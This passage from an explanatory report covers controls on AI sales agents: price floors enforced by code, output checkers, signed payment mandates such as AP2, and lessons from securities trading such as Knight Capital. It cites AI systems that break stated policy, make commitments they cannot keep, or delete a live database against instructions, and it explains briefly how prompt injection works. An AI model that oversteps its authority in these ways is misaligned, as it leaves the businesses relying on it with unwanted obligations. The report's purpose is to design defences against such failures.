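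A checker then applies the authority table to the whole draft. The $850 is above the $840 floor, the exposure is $18,000 and Brant has ordered nothing else in the past 30 days, so the draft passes. If delivery had cost $1,400, Calder would have received only $830 per pump, and the checker would have sent the draft to Maria Lund in sales. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, so Lund should see $830 next to the $840 floor rather than a transcript of the chat. IMDA also advises denying an action by default when the approval process fails, so no quotation goes out if nobody can reach Lund or her deputy.

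Finally, an issuing service gives the $18,000 quotation a number, Q-1042, and an expiry time at the end of the day. It locks the terms, so any change needs a new number. It also checks the daily cap and adds the $18,000 to the day's total in a single step. Suppose the system has already committed $380,000 of its $400,000 daily cap and two customers each request an $18,000 quotation at the same moment. If the service checked first and added later, both quotations could pass, taking the total to $416,000. Chat and email must use the same service so that simultaneous requests through different channels can't exceed the cap in the same way.

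Some commercial products divide the work in a similar way. Salesforce's *Configure, Price, Quote (CPQ) Software Explained*, a vendor's account, describes how AI can suggest discounts and summarise quotes while fixed workflows enforce discount thresholds, approvals and contract terms. Microsoft's *Sales Order Agent*, also a vendor's account, describes a system within Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software, that reads emailed requests, finds the customer and the items, checks stock and prepares a PDF quotation. Staff can see which entries the AI made and which Business Central generated. The system's permissions restrict the pages and records it can use, but they don't cap the discount on a quotation it is allowed to edit, so a seller needs a separate rule on value.

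### Why an instruction is a weaker limit

A prompt is text that the model reads along with the customer's messages. If Calder writes "never sell below $840" in the prompt, the model will usually comply, but nothing prevents it from writing $750. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of an AI coding tool that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. In one test in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), giving Claude Sonnet 5 the written policy sharply reduced violations, but the violation rate was still 13 to 15 per cent.

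With a check outside the model, the model can propose $750, but the issuing service won't create the quotation. IMDA recommends fixed limits of this kind over instructions, especially for riskier actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that checks every action an AI system proposes against formal rules and blocks any that fail. In a customer-service test, five models took at least 33 forbidden actions without the program and none with it.

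Most of the models also completed more tasks when the program explained a refusal than when it merely refused. Calder should be careful about copying this, because a model told that $750 is below an $840 floor may reveal the floor to the buyer. The checker could return "needs approval from sales" instead, and Calder can leave the floor out of the prompt.

Fixed checks work poorly when compliance depends on what somebody said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested AI systems on airline bookings, where the policy required steps such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Fixed checks that could not read the conversation blocked valid requests as well as forbidden ones. With these checks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts fell from 72 to 58 per cent. With a second model that read the conversation, the share was 78 per cent.

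Calder can avoid much of this problem by turning speech into data. For example, it can show Brant a summary with a "confirm" button and have the checker look for the click, rather than using a second model to judge whether Brant agreed to the delivery date. It can keep model-based checks for rules that are hard to define, such as whether a sentence amounts to an indemnity, and send doubtful cases to a person. Model-based checks also make mistakes. In *AgentPolicyForge*, three models that reviewed proposed actions from outside had violation rates of about 10 to 17 per cent.

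### Checking the final terms

Checking the draft is not enough if the model can change the deal afterwards. Suppose Q-1042 passes the check at $900, but the model's covering message then adds two free pumps, which takes the sale below the floor. The checker therefore has to examine everything that will reach the buyer, including the covering message and attachments.

If a reviewer using Microsoft's system changes a quotation after the AI has drafted the email, Microsoft instructs the reviewer to discard the email and have the system write another with the updated attachment. A reviewer who forgets could approve one set of terms and send another. Calder can prevent this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if even one character does. Just before sending, the issuing service compares this fingerprint with that of the outgoing text and cancels the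 approval if they differ.

### Offers made in conversation

The design so far controls the formal quotation, but the model can still type "You can have them for $750" in the chat. Security software usually restricts actions such as writing to an order database, but under contract law a chat message can itself create a commitment. BMW Toronto's chatbot used only text messages to propose locking in a deal.

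A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent* describes a setting that let a company stop the agent from creating quotes and orders while it continued to handle email with customers. If no one reviewed those emails, the agent might have agreed to a price in one of them. Microsoft's current documentation requires staff to approve every outgoing message.

Such commitments can be hard to spot. If Brant writes, "So $750 each and we have a deal?" and the model replies, "Yes, perfect", the reply contains no price, quantity or legal term. The model might also promise to hold a price until Friday, although it has no way to reserve stock or remember the promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines promises of later action, such as reminders, that the software had no means of carrying out, and warns that users may believe something has been arranged when it hasn't.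 A court could also enforce a seller's promise to hold the price even though no software recorded it.

One remedy is to let code write the price. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where fixed rules set the suppliers' prices and decide whether they accept an offer, while a language model only words the decisions. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design and instructs the model to repeat the exact price it receives. A model may not follow such an instruction, so *E-Commerce Bench* adds a check that rejects an acceptance unless its price is within 0.005 yuan of the supplier's standing quote. Calder could go further and have the model leave a blank, which code would fill with "$900 per pump under quotation Q-1042".

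Templates add almost no delay, but they make conversation stiff and cover only the terms their designers thought of. Even the marketplace of Fan and colleagues left one commitment, joining a supplier's membership programme, in free text. If a classifier detected that a buyer's messages appeared to agree to join, the system charged 1,000 yuan.

Calder could also screen every outgoing message. Code can instantly block any message with a price that didn't come from the issuing service, but it would also block a harmless reply about the customer's $20,000 budget and miss "same price as last time". A model that reads the whole conversation can catch more. Tang and colleagues used a model to check each reply for promises made without the necessary action, then had the original model rewrite the flagged replies. With no tools available, four small models failed in 45.9 per cent of replies, and rewriting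 reduced this by 42.5 percentage points. A stern instruction in the prompt did almost as well without tools. When the models had a scheduling tool, the instruction increased refusals of requests they could have served by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for rewriting.

The checker caught 92 per cent of the failures that human annotators had identified, but the annotators disagreed with about three in ten of its flags. It flagged 29.2 per cent of all replies, which at 600 messages a day would mean about 175 rewrites. Calder would probably see fewer flags with a stronger model, since the one frontier model in the study failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies without tools. But a larger share of the flags might then be false alarms, because the annotators' sample deliberately included many replies with promises. The checker also works only on finished messages, so the chat can't show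 words as the model writes them.

A third remedy is to keep prices out of the chat and send a link to the quotation. Brant clicks the link, sees the terms of Q-1042 on a page that the model cannot edit, and accepts there. Because of the extra step, some buyers will give up or ask the model to summarise the page. The chat should display a notice next to the link that only the numbered quotation sets the price. But if the model has just promised $750, the page may not protect Calder, just as the correct rule on another page did not protect Air Canada.

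Having a person approve every message is the most cautious remedy and the slowest. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. In Microsoft's standard process, a person reviews the incoming request, the quotation email, the customer's order and the confirmation. If each review takes two minutes, an order takes eight minutes of staff time. The customer also has to wait for a reviewer to become free, which can work for email but hardly for live chat.

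Calder's best choice is probably to combine the cheaper methods. It can put every price on a linked page, block unapproved figures with code, and run the slower model-based check only once price, delivery or another contract term has come up. Messages that fail a check can go to a person, while answers about flow rates go out immediately.

### Old prices, duplicate orders and the wrong customer

A quotation can pass every check and still be wrong if the data behind it is out of date. Microsoft warns that new product information can take up to 15 minutes to become searchable. C.H. Robinson's AI system answers about seventeen requests in that time. If Calder's costs rise, its pricing engine should use the new figures immediately, not a copy that it refreshes overnight.

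The expiry time limits how long a buyer can accept an old price. Calder can also recheck the price when Brant replies, but this helps only if the quotation was indicative. For true offers, the issuing service should list all open quotations that used the old cost, so that Calder can try to withdraw them before buyers accept.

Old documents cause similar errors. Cyber Sierra, a company whose AI system fills in security questionnaires, found that the system relied on expired policies. In a case study published by IMDA, the company describes adding version and expiry data so that the system used only current documents. Calder can exclude old price lists in the same way instead of telling the model to ignore them.

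A backlog can also make a reply out of date. According to Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent*, if a company uses up its prepaid credits, the system stops reading new emails but still sends replies it has already prepared. It could send a quotation based on a customer's earlier request while the customer's correction remains unread. When credits are available again, the system works through the unread mail. Microsoft suggests clearing old requests first and offers a daily limit on emails.

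Duplicate orders often occur because a buyer doesn't know whether the first message arrived. Microsoft's system adds a new email to an existing task if it belongs to the same thread and otherwise opens a new task, so a buyer who follows up in a fresh email might end up with two orders. Calder should allow only one order per quotation number. If Brant accepts Q-1042 twice, the service returns the first order instead of creating another. It can also refer any new request that repeats a customer's purchase-order number.

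A system that mixes up customers can give one buyer another's prices. Microsoft matches the sender's email address to a customer and then limits the system to that customer's quotes and orders. If no customer matches, it hides all quotes and orders. An email address is weaker proof of identity than a login because senders can forge it. Calder should also load only Brant's records into the conversation, since the model can't reveal another customer's discount that it never received. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, goes further, saying in an account published by IMDA that the AI in its payroll system receives reference codes while salaries and bank details stay in a separate secure environment.

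### Customers who press for concessions

Some buyers will argue, flatter or invent reasons until a model concedes. Fan and colleagues rejected using a language model alone as the seller because it would stay "persuadable", and a skilled negotiator could talk it into selling below its minimum price.

Calder's pricing engine can still bargain. For an order of twenty pumps, it might start at $950, then drop to $920 and finally $900. The model can explain each price politely, but nothing the buyer writes changes the prices.

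A buyer may still influence the facts that go into the calculation. If Brant claims to have bought 200 pumps last year and the model enters that number, the engine may follow its rules correctly and still apply a loyalty discount that Brant hasn't earned. Calder should take order history from its own accounts and ask a person to check any claim about a rival's price. Under these rules, Calder will occasionally lose a sale when an honest customer has an unusual reason for a discount, unless the system passes the request to Lund.

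### Keeping a record for a dispute

If Brant later claims that Calder offered it pumps at $750, Calder will have to establish what happened from records, because no employee may remember the exchange. Baker McKenzie expects that companies will have to explain what their AI systems did, and advises them to build in logging before a dispute arises. For each quotation, Calder should keep:

- the versions of the authority table, price list, template, prompt and model in use at the time;
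- the inputs, including the customer's messages, account record and cost data;
- the result of every check, including drafts that failed;
- the name of anyone who approved the terms, the time, and what that person saw;
- the exact words sent and received, with times.

The dated authority table shows the price floor that day. The inputs can show whether an employee typed the wrong price or the software changed it, which may decide whether German law lets Calder avoid the sale. The times can show whether a withdrawal reached Brant before Brant accepted.

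Calder needs to save what appeared on the buyer's screen as well as the entry in its database. If the chat displayed $750, a database entry of $900 is poor evidence of what the buyer was offered. Joan Parker-Grennan's £1 million claim against the National Lottery's operator relied on a screenshot.

Calder can rerun the pricing engine and the checker on the saved inputs. If they again produce $900, the error probably arose later, when the model wrote the message. Rerunning the model proves much less, because it may write something different the second time. The model's written reasoning may help, but IMDA cautions that such reasoning may not accurately describe what the system did.

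IMDA also recommends logs that nobody can delete. To show that it has not edited its log, Calder could send its auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every evening. If anybody later altered an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. IMDA recommends a review process for changes to the system too, but suggests that minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may need only a light review. That seems too relaxed for a system that quotes prices, because one reworded instruction could remove the words "subject to confirmation" from every reply.

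DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, calls for traceable logs but also points out that organisations may use only the personal data they need. Calder should therefore keep its logs only for a fixed period that covers the time a buyer has to sue, and remove personal details unrelated to the deal.

The record may also help Brant. If it shows that the checker had stopped forty drafts at $750 that month before one got through, Calder will struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have expected the error.

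## Showing the other side what a system may agree to

Calder's records help only once a dispute has begun. A limit the counterparty can read before the deal may prevent a dispute, because a counterparty that has seen the limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed the system had wider authority.

Suppose Brant Farms also uses an AI system and tells it to buy twenty pumps from Calder, but the system orders sixty. If Calder knew nothing about the instruction, it would have a good case for holding Brant to the order. If the order came with a signed record authorizing only twenty pumps, Calder would have to explain why it accepted sixty.

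A signed record of this kind, which the counterparty can check, is called a mandate. The signature matters because Brant's system could write "I am authorised to buy sixty pumps" even if it were not.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI systems. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks a language model into following an attacker's instructions. AP2 therefore treats the buyer's AI system as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out every check.

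The protocol splits the buyer's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the system may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the system may pay and goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the provider that holds the buyer's card details.

A buyer who is present when the order is ready approves both mandates for that exact order. A buyer who wants the system to shop alone approves "open" mandates in advance. These list conditions instead of a particular order. When the system finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. Each open mandate names that key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it without the key.

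| Document | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shop | The order, including items and prices |
| Open checkout mandate | The buyer, or the AI system's provider | Acceptable items, quantities and shops, and an expiry time |
| Open payment mandate | The buyer, or the AI system's provider | Price ceiling, permitted payees and an expiry time |
| Closed checkout mandate | The AI system | A fingerprint of the shop's signed checkout |
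| Closed payment mandate | The AI system | The exact amount, payee and card, and the same fingerprint |

As the table shows, the buyer's signature can come from either the buyer or the company that provides the AI system. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer can sign with a digital credential that the shop trusts. The provider can sign after getting the buyer's consent on a screen that no language model controls, but the shop then has to trust the provider's claim that the buyer agreed.

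### Buying one pair of shoes

The documentation's worked example is the purchase of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, from a demonstration shop. The buyer allows the system to buy one pair from that shop for at most $200 within an hour.

1. The AI system drafts the two open mandates, and the buyer approves them on the secure screen, for example with a fingerprint.
2. The system puts the shoes in a basket. The shop signs a checkout for one pair at $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
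3. The system signs a closed payment mandate for $199 and sends it to the card provider with the open one. The provider checks the amount and the payee, then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card details.
4. The system sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the signatures are valid, the mandate has not expired, the fingerprint matches its latest checkout, and the shop, model and quantity are all permitted.
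5. The shop starts the payment, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the price has risen to $209, the card provider must refuse to issue the token. If the basket contains two pairs or a different model, the shop must reject the order and return a receipt with an error. Some errors are final, but if the mandate includes a condition the shop's software doesn't recognise or can't check, the shop can ask the buyer to come back and approve the actual order. If the shop ignored the mismatch and shipped two pairs, its own copy of the mandate would be evidence against it.

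The shop runs its checks without seeing the $200 ceiling. This protects the buyer, since a shop that knew the ceiling could raise its price from $199 to $200. But an unseen limit does little to weaken the shop's claim that it reasonably relied on the order. If the card provider's software failed and let a $209 payment through, the shop could truthfully say it didn't know $209 was over the limit.

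A shop also can't tell whether the system is using the same mandate elsewhere. AP2 forbids the system from presenting a mandate for another order unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous one. The payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 does not require them to. If Brant's system broke the rule and ordered twenty pumps from Calder and twenty from a rival, both sellers would see a valid mandate for twenty, and Brant might have to pay for forty.

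### From shoes to industrial pumps

AP2 suits a shopper with a card better than a business that buys on account. If Brant orders pumps on 30 days' credit, nobody charges a card when the order goes through, so no card provider checks the ceiling. Calder, the seller, would have to check it, so Brant would have to show Calder the most it was willing to pay.

The standard conditions in a checkout mandate also leave out most contract terms. They cover items, quantities and shops, but not delivery dates, warranties or liability for damage. Companies can define more conditions, such as delivery within 14 days, but a seller's software must treat unrecognized conditions as failed. If the checkout includes a no-returns clause, the fingerprint can prove that Brant's system accepted the clause, but not that Brant had allowed it to do so.

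All these conditions restrict a buyer's system, but Calder mainly wants to show the limits of a seller's system. Calder could safely publish parts of its authority table, such as its limits on order size and delivery time, but not its price floor.

Calder doesn't need to publish its price floor. It can tell buyers in the chat that only quotations signed with its key are binding. Brant's software can verify the signature on quotation Q-1042 immediately, without learning how Calder arrived at $900. If Calder's system then offers $750 in the chat without a signature, Brant has a clear reason to doubt that the offer is binding, unless Calder has honoured unsigned prices before.

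Signing also makes Calder's own errors harder to undo. Under AP2, the shop's signature signals that it will fulfil the order. A guide to combining AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion set of rules for online shopping, describes the checkout, in AP2's words, as formalising "the merchant's offer to the user". That label would not bind a court, but a signed checkout would probably count as an offer. If Calder signs a checkout at $90 per pump, a general website notice that prices need confirmation will probably not help. Calder should therefore keep the signing key in its issuing service, where the model can't use it and every quotation has already passed the checks.

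### What the other payment schemes prove

A seller may want to verify whose system it is dealing with, whether the system may charge a particular card, or whether it may agree to terms such as a warranty or delivery date. Most schemes from card networks and AI companies focus on payment.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, mainly proves a system's identity. An approved shopping system signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from other bots. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to let users authorise and control what a system does for them. It works with AP2.

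The payment token designed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe proves only permission to pay. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the token works once, for one shop and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, a later reference for the same design, keeps those limits, and neither version of the token lists the goods. If Brant's system used such a token and Brant later denied ordering a particular model, Calder could show it had permission to charge the card but would need other records to prove what Brant had ordered.

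On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced a different approach, a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa that requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The resulting record is stronger evidence than a spending ceiling because it shows that the user approved the actual order. However, the user has to be present for each purchase, so the wallet doesn't help a company that wants its system to buy overnight.

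A single approval also can't control spending over several months. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who allows $300 a month for groceries. A fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, the technical body that manages card-payment specifications, published a draft framework for such cases on 1 September. EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where shops and card issuers could look up what a consumer has authorised and track the current state of that authorisation. The same idea could stop Brant's system from using one mandate with two pump sellers, provided both sellers checked the record. The draft doesn't cover how to identify AI systems, which EMVCo may address in later publications.

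| Scheme | Identity | Permission to pay | Permission to agree terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The system holds the key named in the mandate | Yes, within the payment conditions | Items, quantities and shops |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, its main purpose | Not its main purpose | No |
| OpenAI and Stripe's token | Not its purpose | Yes, for one checkout | No |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user passes a security check | Yes, for each approved purchase | The user approves the items and total each time |
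| EMVCo's draft | Left for later | Yes, across several purchases | Only as far as the recorded instructions cover them |

The industry is trying to bring these schemes together. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop common specifications. It says members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. Common specifications may answer a doubt raised in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* about whether one company's framework can become the industry's standard. McConvey (2026) reported in September that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are also working to make their protocols compatible.

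Published figures give little idea of how many purchases carry a mandate. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but a firm can support a protocol without using it. OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, yet it has opened the wallet only to American Pro subscribers. Its previous attempt, Instant Checkout, is a reason for caution because OpenAI launched it in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

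Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, even shops that have adopted UCP use AP2 mandates only if both the shop and the buyer's platform declare support. So for now, a seller who receives an order without a mandate has little reason to conclude that the system that placed it lacks authority.

### Credentials for companies

A genuine mandate can come from someone with no authority to grant it. If a seasonal worker at Brant uses a fingerprint to approve a $50,000 purchase, the signature proves that the worker approved it. Calder also needs to know whether the worker can commit the company, and which company that is.

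The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company, mainly for financial trading and reporting. The foundation that oversees it has added a verifiable version, the vLEI, a signed digital credential that software can check. Related credentials name a person and their role, which may be official, such as chief executive, or defined by the company, such as purchasing manager.

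The vLEI handles limits by entity well. A buyer dealing with the Calder group could verify that Calder Canada, and not Calder Holdings, had signed a quotation. The vLEI doesn't handle limits by value, because the standard role credentials have no field for an amount of money. They also name people, not software. Brant could issue its AI system a further credential with a $20,000 limit and link it to the purchasing manager's credential, but Calder's software would have to be able to read it.

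A credential that states a role but no spending limit could even increase Brant's risk. If Brant gives a verified "purchasing manager" credential to someone who may spend only $5,000, Brant itself creates the appearance that this person has the usual powers of a purchasing manager, and a seller could reasonably assume that they do.

The European Commission proposed the European Business Wallet in November 2025 to let companies and public bodies identify themselves, sign documents and exchange official records across the EU. It would also let them manage who may represent them, which is closer to what Calder and Brant need. A record of representation could in principle state that a particular system may commit Brant to orders of up to €20,000. Businesses would still have to agree on a common format for that limit before a seller's software could apply it.

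### What a valid signature leaves open

AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as an answer to a model's mistaken purchases. The mandates do limit the damage, since the shoe buyer can't lose more than $200. But the AI system writes the mandate that the buyer signs, and the specification doesn't cover how the system works out what the buyer wants.

Mandates protect sellers at least as much as buyers. Suppose Brant's manager asks for "twenty pumps for the new irrigation line", and the system drafts a mandate for a model that clogs in sandy water. The manager approves the mandate and the order matches it, so every check passes. The mandate now helps Calder, because Brant will find it very hard to deny that it authorised twenty pumps of that model.

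The manager may not have read the screen carefully either. In Anthropic's experiment, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a list of purchase conditions is probably less alarming than that. The figures can also be wrong. AP2 defines the ceiling for one purchase in cents, so $200 is written as 20,000, but its example of a total budget is 1,000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who entered a $200 budget as 20,000 might authorise $20,000, and the signature would still be valid.

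A court may also consider evidence other than the mandate. If Brant has paid for three earlier orders that exceeded their mandates, or its manager has told Calder by email not to worry about the limit, Calder can argue that Brant's conduct gave its system wider authority. AP2 does not cover how disputes are resolved and is meant only to supply evidence to the payment networks. Even if a card network refunds Brant, Calder may still be able to sue for the price under the contract.

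Regular trading partners can remove some of this doubt in a framework contract, which may also list the systems each side may use. Brant would want a clause under which its system's orders bind it only if they fall within a valid mandate, and only a named director can waive that limit. Calder would want a clause that makes any order within the mandate binding on Brant, even if the system misinterpreted its instructions. With both clauses, Brant would bear the cost of the pumps that clog, and Calder would bear the risk of shipping sixty pumps when the mandate allowed twenty.

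## What automated securities trading shows about compulsory limits

A stockbroker in the United States must have limits on its systems, while Brant and Calder can choose whether to agree on limits for theirs. On a stock exchange, an order to buy 100 shares at up to $40 works like a binding offer. Once the exchange's computers match it with an order to sell, often in well under a second, both sides are committed. Programs have placed such orders for decades, mostly by following fixed rules, without anyone reviewing each one.

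### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, six months after the "flash crash" of 6 May, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within an afternoon. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar private system. Most investors can't, so they trade under a broker's identity. Some brokers had let customers' software send orders straight to the exchange unchecked. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) makes the broker responsible for controls on those orders too.

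The broker needs automatic controls that are reasonably designed to block an order before it leaves if:

- it would take the customer over a preset credit limit, or the broker over a preset capital limit, counting all orders together;
- its price or size is outside a set range, either alone or combined with other orders over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate an earlier order.

Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $10 million. The customer has bought shares for $7 million and has orders for another $2.5 million not yet filled. A new order for $600,000 would bring the total to $10.1 million, so the broker's software should stop it. A system that counted only completed trades would let it through.

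The rule requires brokers to have limits but lets each broker choose its own thresholds, which must be appropriate to its business. It is much stricter about who operates the limits. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own control, even if the customer has better software. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, it may hand over specific regulatory compliance checks, but only to a customer that is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

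The closest European rules are Article 17 of the EU directive MiFID II and a detailed regulation that supplements it, both of which have applied since January 2018. They require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have price ranges, maximum order sizes and limits on the number of messages they send, as well as a "kill" function that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once. The trading system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee restarts it.

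### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its software produced millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to different trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors that morning, and Knight had written new code for it. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

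Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

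Knight did have controls, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the best market price (9.5 per cent) | It didn't apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order |
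| A screen showing the firm's positions | It didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy |
| Automatic emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the opening | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit before anyone could have read the figure on a screen. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left for the market. Its earlier checks examined the 212 orders going into SMARS, which were fine. A simple comparison of the orders going in and coming out could have revealed the fault.

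Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because it left Power Peg on those servers too, and new orders activated it.

Knight paid a penalty of $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case it had brought under the rule. The penalty was under 3 per cent of the trading loss, so the threat of a fine can hardly have been Knight's main reason to be careful.

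The rule itself had not been enough either. It had applied to Knight for about a year, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. But the department had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. A company does much the same when it responds to a chatbot's wrong price by adding a sentence to the prompt.

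### Cancelling a clearly erroneous trade

Knight had to keep most of its trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled only those in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30 per cent.

Exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous", which Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) defines as one with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. In practice the decision depends mainly on price. Nasdaq compares the disputed price with a reference price, normally that of the last sale on any US market just before the trade. The thresholds in Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* are wider outside regular hours (9:30 am to 4 pm), when fewer people trade and prices jump about more:

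| Reference price | Regular hours, where review is available | Before the opening and after the close |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40, and at 8 am a faulty program buys 1,000 shares at $44. The price is 10 per cent too high, which meets the threshold, so Nasdaq can cancel the trade and save the buyer $4,000. If the program pays $43.99, the difference is just under 10 per cent, so the trade will normally stand and the buyer will have overpaid by $3,990.

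The buyer at $44 must also complain in writing within 30 minutes of the trade, which here means by 8:30. Nasdaq may accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade if the price was off by more than three times the threshold (here, above $52) or broke the share's high or low for the past year. Nasdaq usually decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and always before regular trading starts on the next trading day. It charges $250 for each failed complaint after the first two in a month, which discourages traders from complaining whenever they regret a purchase.

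The threshold for cancelling trades rises when an error affects many stocks at once. If a complaint covers 20 or more stocks traded within five minutes, Nasdaq cancels only trades at least 30 per cent from the reference price. An error that widespread may involve so many trades that cancelling them could cause more disruption than letting them stand. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, sets the same thresholds for trades made away from the exchanges in its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*.

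During regular hours, though, exchanges now rarely cancel trades. Their computers calculate a range around each share's average recent price and prevent trades outside it. For a large company's shares, the range is usually 5 per cent either way. If the average is $40, an order to buy at $44 can't trade above $42. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) confirms that trades within the range stand, with a few exceptions, such as trades made after the share's main exchange had halted trading. The thresholds for regular hours therefore matter mainly for the few securities that have no price range.

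After the flash crash, by contrast, the exchanges had to deal with trades already made. They cancelled only those priced at least 60 per cent away from the reference price, 20,761 in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Someone who had sold at 55 per cent below the reference price was still bound by the sale. The exchanges chose the 60 per cent figure after the crash, so no trader could have relied on it when trading.

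American exchanges planned to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, and they are using both methods. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets an overnight price range of 20 per cent for most shares. The exchange NYSE Arca will also review overnight trades on the same basis as other trades outside regular hours, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). If a share closed and last sold at $40, a purchase at $45 would be inside the overnight range, which ends at $48, but the buyer could still ask the exchange to cancel it.

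### What an ordinary seller can copy

The judges in *Quoine v B2C2* had to examine what a programmer knew about a possible mistake. Nasdaq mostly has to compare two prices and check the time, and it can cancel a trade even if the other side suspected nothing. Calder could write a similar rule into its framework contract with Brant. For example, either company could cancel a sale if the price differed by 20 per cent or more from a dated price list that both held, as long as it gave notice within one working day.

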